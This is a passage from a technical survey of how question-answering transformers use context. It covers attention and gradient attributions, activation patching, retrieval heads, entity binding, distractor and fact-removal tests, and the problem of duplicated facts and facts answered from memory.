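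Their tests covered only the classification tasks. When they forced the model to weight all words equally, it did almost as well on two news datasets (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets can't support conclusions about attention. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on a medical task, recognizing diabetes from hospital notes. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied a lot on some examples, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights less striking.

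Next, they trained a complete rival model to make the same predictions with different attention, by minimizing

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the rival $a$ and the original $b$, the second is the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. They found such rivals, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had reported. On film reviews, one rival scored 0.906, about the same as the original, but its attention weights were clearly different.

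Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the rival's weights were as meaningful as the original's by giving both to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival's. The original weights thus contain information about which words matter for the task. That is useful, but it is a weaker property than faithfulness, since a word can be informative about a review without being what the original model relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful one, and that the existence of rivals should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation".

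The argument from alternative weights was always weaker for question answering. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights changed the predictions on the CNN questions. This makes sense, because a review can have many words that indicate its verdict, while the answer to a question may appear in only one place. Attention's poor agreement with gradients and word removal is the more serious evidence against it here, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't dispute that evidence.

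Part of the problem is that different attention weights can produce the same output from a transformer's head. Suppose a head's output is a single number, and three tokens contribute 0, 1 and 2 to it. Putting all the weight on the second token gives 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Brunner and colleagues proved that this is generally possible in BERT's heads when the input is longer than 65 tokens, because each head's output has only 64 independent dimensions. SQuAD's passages, at 100 to 300 words, are well over that length. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out. When they did so, a peak of attention to BERT's separator marker in the middle layers disappeared, so that peak had no effect on the heads' outputs.

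*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that most of the early experiments used classifiers. But recent work mostly treats attention as a description of where information can flow, which leaves open whether the model uses it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites older studies in which heads with high attention weights were among the least important when researchers removed them. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models were told not to use a certain word. The word's mention in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it didn't. These figures are averages over all heads, though, and the retrieval results show that such averages can hide large differences between heads.

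One compromise is to combine attention with gradients. Grad-SAM, a method that *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and sets negative gradients to zero:

$$g_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\Big)$$

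Here $y$ is the model's output, such as its score for "cats". A large attention weight on a separator marker gets a Grad-SAM score of zero if changing the weight would not affect the answer. But Grad-SAM uses the gradient only at the actual input, so it has the weakness that integrated gradients are meant to avoid. If the model's score for "cats" is already near its maximum, the attention that raised it can get a Grad-SAM score close to zero.

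## Interventions inside the model: does the matching cause the answer?

Attention weights and gradients describe an unaltered run of the model. To find out whether an answer depends on a particular hidden state, researchers change only that state and see what the model answers. The usual technique is activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another.

For Emily's question, patching needs two versions of the text. In the original, Emily is a wolf and the answer is "cats". In the other version, "Emily is a wolf" becomes "Emily is a sheep". The context also contains "Sheep are afraid of wolves", so the answer is now "wolves". The experiment then has four steps:

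1. Run the model on the original text and record the probability of "wolves".
2. Run it on the sheep version, record the same probability and save the hidden states.
3. Run the original again, but after layer 6, say, replace the hidden state of the question's "Emily" with the one saved from the sheep version. Let the later layers run as usual.
4. Record the probability of "wolves" once more.

The effect of the patch is the share of the difference between the two versions that this one vector carries over:

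$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{sheep}}-p_{\text{original}}}$$

An effect near 1 would mean that the answer depends on what this vector contains about Emily at layer 6. It would also support the earlier guess that the representation of "Emily" in the question already contains the fact that she is a wolf by that layer. An effect near 0 would mean that the vector lacks this information or that the information reaches the answer by another route.

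Changing "Wolves are afraid of cats" to "Wolves are afraid of sheep" would not give a useful second version for BERT, because BERT answers by marking a position in the text. The correct position would be the same in both versions, so a patch would have no difference in position to transfer.

A patched vector can affect the answer through every later layer. Causal mediation analysis separates these routes by setting later components back to their original values, except along the route of interest.

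Even a large effect would not show that the matching causes the answer, because the patch replaces the whole vector. This changes what the vector contains as well as which sentences it is close to.

### Circuits for answering from the text and from memory

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) used patching to look for circuits, which are small sets of attention heads and feed-forward steps responsible for a task. They studied Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, and later Llama-3-70B.

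A language model can often answer a factual question from its training, without using the text it is given. To tell which source a model was using, Basu and colleagues took 1,000 factual questions and had another model write a passage for each. In one set, they replaced the answer with a similar but false one, so that a model that gave this answer must have taken it from the passage. For example, a passage about Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, placed it in Africa. In the other set, they replaced the answer with a dash, so that the model had to answer from memory.

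They also made a corrupted version of each question and context, with an unrelated subject and answer. They copied the output of one component at a time from the corrupted run into the normal one, at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its next word. They then restored the other components to their normal values, leaving only that component's direct effect on the output. A component's score was 1 minus the probability that the patched model gave to its original answer. They combined the highest-scoring components until the joint score passed a threshold.

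About ten attention heads were enough for a score above 0.95 when the model answered from the text. Answers from memory needed more than 30 heads, and the feed-forward steps mattered more. But in Llama-3-8B, a single feed-forward step also scored 0.9 for answers from the text.

Basu and colleagues describe the overlap between the two circuits as low. That fits Vicuna, where 3 of the 14 heads they list for answering from the text are also on the list for memory. The circuits in Llama-3-8B are less separate than the description suggests, because 6 of the 14 text heads are also on the memory list. That list has 83 of the model's 1,024 heads, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about one.

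The circuits were tested by ablating them on other questions. On NQ-Swap, a dataset whose passages contain substituted answers, cutting the text circuit's direct connections to the output reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.12. Ablating a random circuit reduced accuracy less. The text circuit's heads are clearly important for extracting an answer from the text.

Basu and colleagues also made a model switch from using its memory to using the context. On questions it had answered from memory, they multiplied the largest attention score on the context by 10 in every head of the circuit's top three attention layers. The model then gave the substitute answer from the context in 92% of cases. Switching off the top feed-forward steps of the memory circuit had the same effect in 68% of cases.

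Multiplying the scores by 10 is a drastic change, however, because it happens before they become weights. If a token's score goes from 3 to 30, its exponential in the attention formula grows by a factor of $e^{27}$, or about 500 billion, and the head attends almost entirely to that token. The experiment therefore shows that the heads can force an answer from the text, but not that ordinary differences in their attention decide where an answer comes from.

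The experiments also do not test question-fact matching. Basu and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, so they traced how an answer gets from the text to the output, but not how the question's tokens help to select that answer.

### Reading the source from one head

Some heads in the text circuit concentrate their attention on the answer's words in the context. Basu and colleagues used this to build ATTNATTRIB, a method that traces an answer's source using a single head (head 30 of layer 18 in Vicuna).

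Each time the model writes a token of its answer, ATTNATTRIB finds the span of the context, usually a sentence, that contains that head's highest attention weight, and saves the span and the weight. When the answer is complete, it sorts the saved spans by weight and returns the top few. The model computes these weights anyway, so no extra run is needed.

For Emily's question, the head would presumably attend to "cats" as the model writes "cats", and ATTNATTRIB would return "Wolves are afraid of cats". It would probably miss "Emily is a wolf", which contains no part of the answer. The method has the same weakness on yes-or-no comparison questions, because the text contains no "yes" to attend to. Its F1 on these was 0.14, rising to 0.48 when the model was prompted to include supporting words from the text.

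More seriously, Basu and colleagues found that even when the model answers from memory, the head still attends strongly to the place in the text where the answer should be. A model could answer "Antarctica" from memory while ATTNATTRIB highlights the sentence with the dash. They added the highlighted text to the prompt, which improved accuracy by up to 9%. But because the head attends to the text whether the answer comes from there or from memory, a reader can't rely on it to tell where an answer came from.

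### Disabling the heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, started from a simpler idea of what a useful head does. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating it. A head copies a token if the model writes that token while the head attends most to the same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

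$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head counted as a retrieval head if its score averaged at least 0.1 over about 600 tests per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect.

In a more realistic test, Mistral-7B answered questions about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads reduced F1 by 9.2% and 23.1%, presumably for two different numbers of heads, while masking random heads made no significant difference. So retrieval heads matter for ordinary extractive questions too, but the model could still answer many questions without them.

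For questions that need several facts, masking the heads made little difference on three benchmarks, including MuSiQue, when Mistral had to answer immediately. Wu and colleagues suggest the model was answering from memory. When it reasoned step by step, masking considerably worsened its performance, and it often overlooked important information in the prompt. This makes sense if the heads copy facts into the reasoning. A model has to copy "wolf" to write out "Emily is a wolf", but not to answer "cats" straight away.

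Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal responses to everyday prompts over responses they generated with their retrieval heads masked. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of long-text tasks at 128,000 tokens from 46.40 to 48.68. When the responses were instead generated with randomly chosen non-retrieval heads masked, training raised the score to 47.19, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on retrieval heads.

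With Qwen3-8B the improvement was smaller, from 44.73 to 45.62, and masking heads completely at random gave 45.86. Ma and Okazaki's explanation is that a few heads do most of the copying in Llama, while Qwen spreads it across more heads, so the unmasked ones can compensate.

All these results concern copying, the last step in producing an answer. A retrieval head has to attend to "cats" rather than "sheep", but its retrieval score doesn't explain how the question determines which word it copies.

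### How a question leads to the right fact

Research on binding comes closer to explaining this. Binding is how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity, for example that "wolf" belongs to "Emily" and "mouse" to "Jessica".

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B short texts about two people, for instance one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The question was which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag to each hidden state, with one tag for the first pair and another for the second. For the attribute $a$ in pair $k$,

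$$h = f(a) + b(k)$$

where $f(a)$ represents the country and $b(k)$ the tag. Names get tags in the same way, though the vectors differ from those for countries.

To test this, they averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the two tags, $\Delta=b(1)-b(0)$. Adding $\Delta$ to the hidden states at "France" and subtracting it from those at "Thailand" should swap the tags while leaving the countries as they were. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. These are the shares of questions it still answered according to the original text, after a correction for its general preference for some answers:

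| Change to the hidden states | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Change the countries by random vectors of the same size | 0.98 | 1.00 |

This is strong evidence that the tags cause the answer. The random vectors rule out general damage as the explanation, and the recovery after both swaps shows that the answer depends on whether the name and the country have corresponding tags.

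In a harder version, similar to Emily's question, the text says that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and that the person living in Paris likes tan, and the model has to give Elizabeth's favourite colour. LLaMA-65B answered 73% of these questions correctly for one person and 79% for the other. Swapping the countries' tags reduced these figures to 25% and 28%, so a binding can also affect an answer that needs a further fact, here that Paris is the capital of France.

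The tags do not depend on meaning, since nothing about Alice links her more closely to France than to Thailand. They also do not depend on the words' positions when the model answers the question. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information so that the two names appeared to swap places, the answers hardly changed.

The distance between rival tags does matter. When Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs tags that were close together, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%, and it recovered once the tags were far enough apart. But this distance is along a few directions, so a cosine similarity over all the numbers in a hidden state could easily miss it.

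In a multiple-choice task, a different model bound each label to its option without tags, storing the link directly in the option's hidden states.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a related system in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, in which markers of order bind a character, an object and the object's state. The model later retrieves the state through a pointer, a signal that identifies where the information is without containing it. The slides *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, include a pair of stories that can show whether a vector contains a pointer or the answer itself. In the first story, Carla fills a cup with tea, and then Bob fills a bottle with water. In the second, Bob fills his container with beer, and then Carla fills hers with coffee. Suppose we ask what Carla believes is in her cup and patch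 a vector from the second story into the first. The model should output "coffee" if the vector contains the answer, and "water" if it contains a pointer to whatever came second.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order alone is not enough in longer texts. They tested nine models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and used pairs of texts in which three possible mechanisms predict different answers. One such pair is:

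- **Original text:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- **Second text:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves.

Researchers copied the hidden state of the last token from the second text into the original. If the copied state encodes "the second pair", a positional signal, the answer becomes "jam". If it identifies Ann, a lexical signal, the answer becomes "ale". If it points to the word "pie" itself, which they call a reflexive signal, the answer becomes "pie".

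With 20 pairs or groups in the text, the positional signal determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive signals partly compensated for this weakness. In a small Gemma model, a formula combining all three signals matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

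This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the words makes little difference, because "positional" here means the order in which the text introduced the pairs. A hidden state can retain that information even if an experimenter later changes the word's apparent position.

These studies suggest that a model can use order and identity to match a question to the right fact, without relying on closeness of meaning. Words shared by the question and the fact also make closeness harder to measure. A fair score excludes these words, but the model may use a shared name to find the fact.

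### What interventions can miss

If disabling a component leaves the answer unchanged, the component may still have contributed to the original answer. Wu and colleagues found that when they masked only some retrieval heads, the remaining heads could still recover part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park where one should eat it. A model with enough backup heads might recover all of it, making the masked heads look irrelevant.

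Interventions can also put a model into states that no text would produce. In the example with two versions of Emily, the patched run combines a question whose "Emily" is a sheep with a context whose "Emily" is a wolf. If the answer changes, the cause could be the new information or the conflict between question and context. When Feng and Steinhardt changed positions, they likewise created combinations of hidden states that no written sequence would produce. Their random-vector control helps because it shows that not every disturbance has the same effect.

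Patching also tests only what differs between the two texts. If Ann were in the second pair in both texts, a positional signal and a lexical one would predict the same answer, and the experiment couldn't distinguish them. Much of the earlier evidence for a purely positional mechanism came from texts with just two or three pairs.

### Moving the question's hidden states directly

A direct test of whether matching causes the answer would be to move a question's hidden states towards or away from those of a fact and see whether the answer changes. None of these studies did this, and neither did van Aken and colleagues. Feng and Steinhardt's swap comes closest, but it changed the tags of words in the context.

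Take BERT fine-tuned on bAbI and choose a layer. Let $m_F$ be the average hidden state of "Wolves are afraid of cats", leaving out the answer's own token, and let $m_O$ be the average for the other sentences. Then shift every question token by

$$h_i' = h_i + a\,\frac{m_F-m_O}{\lVert m_F-m_O\rVert}$$

A positive $a$ moves the question towards the fact and a negative $a$ moves it away. Recomputing the closeness score $M$ would confirm that the shift had worked. The later layers then run as usual. The control uses a random direction with the same $a$, and a second shift moves the question towards an irrelevant sentence, "Sheep are afraid of wolves". The possible explanations predict different results:

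| Shift of the question's hidden states | If matching causes the answer | If matching is a by-product | If any disturbance does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from "Wolves are afraid of cats" | "cats" becomes less likely | Little change | "cats" becomes less likely |
| Towards "Sheep are afraid of wolves" | "wolves" becomes more likely | Little change | "cats" becomes less likely, with no particular rival gaining |
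| Random direction, same size | Little change | Little change | "cats" becomes less likely |

Random directions may be too weak a control, because a model can be insensitive to most of them. A stricter control would use the direction between two irrelevant sentences. The shift should also be no larger than the differences between ordinary texts. BERT's last layer provides a check on the method, because shifting the question's hidden states there must have no effect, since no answer score uses them.

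The direction towards a sentence also carries information about what the sentence says, so shifting the question's tokens that way could change the answer by passing that information to later layers. Applying the same shift to tokens outside the question, such as the separator marker, would help to detect this. If that changed the answer just as much, the question's closeness to the fact would not explain the change.

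The same experiment would work in a left-to-right model if the context came before the question and the shift excluded the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer. It would be especially informative on questions the model gets wrong. In van Aken and colleagues' example of a wrong answer, the question's hidden states lay close to those of the sentence containing "lectures", the answer the model gave. If that match caused the mistake, moving the question's hidden states to the labelled supporting fact should make the correct answer more likely.

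## Tests that change the text: distractors, removed facts and shortcuts

Researchers can also find out what an answer depends on by adding a misleading sentence to the text or deleting a supporting fact and seeing whether the answer changes. This is simpler because it requires no access to the model's vectors. Albilali, Al-Twairesh and Hosny (2021), in *What does BERT learn from Arabic machine reading comprehension datasets?*, combined this kind of test with van Aken and colleagues' charts.

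### Nonsense sentences in Arabic

Albilali and colleagues fine-tuned AraBERT, a 12-layer BERT trained on Arabic text, to answer questions. Their PCA charts for one question showed the same four phases as in 2019, with the question's tokens beside those of the relevant sentence in layer 7.

They then added a nonsense sentence to each passage. In the main version, they joined the question to a random sentence from the passage that didn't contain the answer, and shuffled the words until the result was unreadable. Two other versions included the answer. These are the F1 scores:

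| Dataset | Original text | Question + sentence | Answer + sentence | Question + answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 81.7 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| XQuAD | 41.0 | 22.4 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| MLQA | 39.6 | 21.6 | 35.4 | 43.7 |
| WikiReading | 68.3 | 58.1 | 66.8 | not reported |

Adding the question's words lowered AraBERT's score by between 18 and 19 points on TyDi QA, XQuAD and MLQA. The relative drop was 23% on TyDi QA but about 45% on XQuAD and MLQA, because AraBERT already scored poorly on those two. The versions that include the answer are harder to interpret, because a model that selects the answer inside the nonsense still gets credit for it. This may be why the score on MLQA went up in one of them.

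Albilali and colleagues conclude that AraBERT relies on matching keywords. One of their examples asks when the footballer Kevin De Bruyne joined Manchester City, and the correct answer is 2015. When the text included a nonsense sentence with the question's words and the year 2012, AraBERT answered 2012. Their plot of layer 7 shows the question's tokens among those of the nonsense sentence and far from those of the supporting fact.

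Like the "lectures" example, this result is what we would expect if closeness shows where an answer came from. But the nonsense sentence contained the question's words and came right after the question, which could have made the two close even if the model did not use the sentence to answer.

In the chart for the original passage, the question's tokens were also far from the supporting fact in layer 7, yet AraBERT correctly answered 2015. This counts against Albilali and colleagues' explanation that the model answered wrongly in the other run because it failed to find the supporting fact in that layer. They also suggest that the charts can reveal errors early, but anyone who used this chart that way would have rejected a correct answer.

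The counterexample is in one respect stronger evidence than the match, because distance on a PCA chart is more reliable than closeness. But Albilali and colleagues print only layers 7 and 11 for this question, so a match might have occurred in a layer between them. The passage also splits the fact over two sentences, one saying that De Bruyne won a German award in 2015 and the next that he joined Manchester City later that year. The researchers don't say whether they coloured both.

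### Sentences that resemble the right one

Distractor tests are older than BERT. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) wrote a program that adds a readable but irrelevant sentence to a SQuAD passage. The program changes key words in the question (for example, "ABC" to "NBC"), invents an answer of the right type, and combines the two into a statement. Crowd workers then correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. For Emily's question, the result might be "Emma is afraid of dogs".

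When the program picked the most damaging of up to five such sentences, the average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the inserted sentence. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2, while one of the better models fell from 80.0 to 46.9.

Before the distractors were added, these models answered from the sentence that counts as the supporting fact on SQuAD. The distractors show that the models had often picked that sentence because it resembled the question, without checking whether it was about ABC or NBC. A chart with the question beside the labelled sentence would look the same whether the model had understood the sentence or only recognized some of its words.

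Training on distractors raised one model's score on the altered passages from 34.8 to 70.4. But the retrained model scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang put the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end and used different invented answers. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar wrong answers.

Distractors also affect newer models, especially in long texts. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions with 128,000 tokens of text. Accuracy was 87.0% when all the distracting passages were easy to dismiss, 72.5% when 10% of them were hard to dismiss, and 62.5% when 80% were. More than half of the total drop had occurred by the 10% level. With 4,000 tokens, making 10% of the distractors hard to dismiss had no noticeable effect.

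In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), changing one document so that it conflicted with the answer lowered a language model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical questions, from 35.1% to 22.8%. But a conflicting document gives even a careful reader a reason to change the answer, so this drop is weaker evidence of superficial matching than the drop Jia and Liang found. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by instructing a language model to write distractors that stay on topic but leave the correct answer unchanged.

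### Right answers without all the labelled facts

HotpotQA's questions are supposed to require two paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately and returns the answer from the one it rates most likely to contain an answer, so it can't combine paragraphs. It scored 67.1, while the best published models at the time scored just under 70.

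One question asks for the former name of the animal that the Lomako Yokokala reserve was set up to protect. One paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and another says people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing anything about the reserve.

People can also answer many of these questions with a supporting paragraph missing. On 200 such questions, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two labelled ones. Min and colleagues also sorted 100 of these questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distracting paragraphs contained no other answer of the right type, and 26 included more conditions than were needed to find the answer. Most of the remaining 12 were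 single-paragraph questions to begin with.

These results show that many labelled facts are unnecessary, but not how often a model that has both facts combines them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate this for any given model. They use "disconnected reasoning" to mean finding each fact without using one to find the other. In their example, the question is which country gained independence in the year the Cold War began. If only one paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, a model can answer "India" without looking up when the Cold War began.

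Their test runs the model twice, removing a different labelled paragraph each time, and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. Suppose the model scores $s_{\text{full}}$ on a question with the full text and the kept answer scores $s_{\text{parts}}$. The part of the score that disconnected reasoning can account for is

$$s_{\text{disconnected}}=\min(s_{\text{full}},\,s_{\text{parts}})$$

XLNet, a transformer from 2019, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting the part of the score due to disconnected reasoning. A much simpler model had about as many points left, so most of XLNet's advantage over it came from better disconnected reasoning.

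The 17.5 points could be an underestimate, because a model that can answer from half the facts may still combine both halves when it has them. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that their test unfairly penalizes a model that learned the missing fact in training and connects it properly.

They found that even identifying the supporting facts doesn't require connecting them. They trained a model on the incomplete texts, where it never saw both facts together, and it identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. Likewise, a probe that picks out both "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats" would not show that BERT had connected the two.

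### Close or far, needed or not

A human label is therefore not proof that the model used a fact. It would be better to compare closeness with what the model needed, counting a sentence as needed if removing it changes the model's answer. This gives four cases:

| | Needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the question** | The nonsense sentence when AraBERT answered 2012, since without it the answer was 2015 | The paragraph about the Lomako reserve, if shared words bring it close while the model just picks the only animal |
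| **Far from the question** | The sentence containing "2015" when AraBERT answered correctly | "Gertrude is a mouse", for a model that works out Emily's answer properly |

The two AraBERT cases are real, while the other two are hypothetical. If closeness is a good guide to what the model relied on, the top right and bottom left cells should be nearly empty.

As with the probes, overall accuracy would be misleading, because most sentences in a passage are neither close nor needed. Precision (the share of close sentences that the model needed) and recall (the share of needed sentences that were close) are more useful. Neither van Aken and colleagues nor Albilali and colleagues report them.

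Deleting the sentence that contains "2015" must change AraBERT's answer, because the model can only select words from the passage and "2015" appears there once. The change therefore doesn't show how the model found the answer. For models that select spans, removal is more informative when the deleted fact doesn't contain the answer, as with "Emily is a wolf".

### Two copies of one fact

Removal can also make a fact look unimportant when it isn't. Take a context where two sentences, $A$ and $B$, each state that Emily is afraid of cats, and no other sentence helps. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the model answers "cats" when it has only the sentences in $S$, and 0 otherwise. Removing one sentence at a time, called leave-one-out, gives

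$$v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\})=1-1=0$$

and the same for $B$, so neither sentence seems to matter. Removing both gives $v(\{A,B\})-v(\varnothing)=1$.

Shapley values, from game theory, are a common remedy. They add the sentences one by one in every possible order and average how much each sentence changes the result when it is added. With the two copies, whichever is added first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages ½. In the original puzzle, the model needs both "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats", so whichever is added second gets 1, and each again averages ½. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish two facts that are both necessary from two that could replace each other. Leave-one-out can, because it gives each fact 1 in the original puzzle and each copy 0.

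Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because they require running the model on every subset of the sentences. Emily's eight sentences have 256 subsets, and 50 sentences would have about a quadrillion. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies exact Shapley values to retrieved documents and notes that the calculation is feasible only for a small number of them.

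Real documents repeat facts often enough for this to matter. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long reports with charts and tables. In a test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions required a fact that also appeared outside the labelled location. In one report, the finding that 92% of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in both forms on page 34, but the label covers only the page 7 chart.

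They gave four models six pages each, always including a copy of the fact, and covered first the labelled location and then every copy they had found. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed correct:

| Model | Labelled location covered | All known copies covered | Only location covered (facts without copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
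| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, depending on the model, covering the labelled location didn't change the answer but covering every copy of the fact did. A leave-one-out test would have correctly shown that these answers didn't depend on the labelled location, but that result could be misread as showing that they didn't depend on the document. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 answers per model. Some answers didn't change in either case because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

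Yuan and colleagues point out that even covering every copy doesn't reveal which one the model read. If the question's hidden states lay near one copy and not the others, that closeness could in principle help identify it, but their study didn't measure closeness.

### Memory as a further copy

A language model may also have learned a fact during training, and editing the text can't remove that knowledge. Basu and colleagues' experiments showed that some models have partly separate circuits for answering from memory. Models that answer by marking a span of the text, such as BERT, are less exposed to this problem, although memory could still influence which words they mark.

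Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced facts instead of removing them. They gave six models retrieved passages, asked for answers with citations, and looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then changed the number throughout the passages and asked again. A model had used the passages if it gave the new number, and had answered from memory if it repeated the old one.

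Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers this test could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was 1.2% for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. A citation did not show that the model had used the passage. In the four largest models tested, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, although every cited passage now gave a different number.

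Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could still produce the original number for 220 of the 425 claims that Abbas and colleagues split up this way. A removal test would classify the passages as unnecessary for those claims. Yet when the passages gave a different number, the model followed them in 191 of the 220 cases. So the model may still use passages that count as "not needed" in the table of four cases. Leave-one-out accordingly did badly at telling answers from memory apart from the others, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

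Replacing a fact has its own problems. The largest Qwen model answered from memory in 8.5% of cases when the new date was 2 to 5 years off and in 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off, so the result depends partly on how believable the change is. A model may also use a passage normally but reject it once it contains an obvious error. In about a quarter of all cases, the same model gave the new number but added that the source seemed wrong. An early version of the experiment left the old numbers in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

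Models still need to read the text to answer harder questions well. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored far lower when given only the question than when also given retrieved text, especially on MuSiQue, though stronger models answered more questions from memory. In *MemoReason* (2026), all nine models did worse on extractive questions when the documents were fictitious instead of factual, six of them significantly. Familiar names seem to help models read, but the paper cautions that the drop in scores alone doesn't show that models copy remembered answers.

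Retrieved text can also cause a model to get questions wrong that it answered correctly from memory. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), this happened on scientific questions at an average rate of 6.7%.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

If an explanation correctly identifies which parts of the text an answer depended on, it should help people predict what happens when those parts change. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested explanations this way in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fine-tuned on HotpotQA.

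In one example, a model was asked whether two films were both documentaries and correctly answered "yes". Integrated gradients and another method that scores single words both highlighted "documentary" in the descriptions of the films. But the model still answered "yes" when the researchers changed one or both occurrences of the word to "romance". A third method, which scores pairs of words, gave little importance to "documentary", so its explanation looked less sensible but predicted the model's behaviour better.

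That third method, which Ye and colleagues developed from an earlier one, applies integrated gradients to attention weights. If $A_\ell$ holds the attention weights of layer $\ell$, and $F$ is the model's output when only that layer's weights change, the scores are

$$A_\ell\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A_\ell)}{\partial A_\ell}\,d\alpha$$

Adding these up over heads and layers gives one score for each pair of words.

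They wrote altered versions of 50 yes-or-no questions and of 50 questions that require one fact to find another, and took 276 SQuAD questions with Jia and Liang's distractors. They then predicted, from the explanation of the original example alone, whether the changes would alter the model's answer. The percentages of correct predictions were:

| Basis for the prediction | Yes-or-no | Two linked facts | SQuAD distractors |
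|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| Best method scoring single words | 72.0 | 76.0 | 67.7 |
| Their method scoring pairs | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

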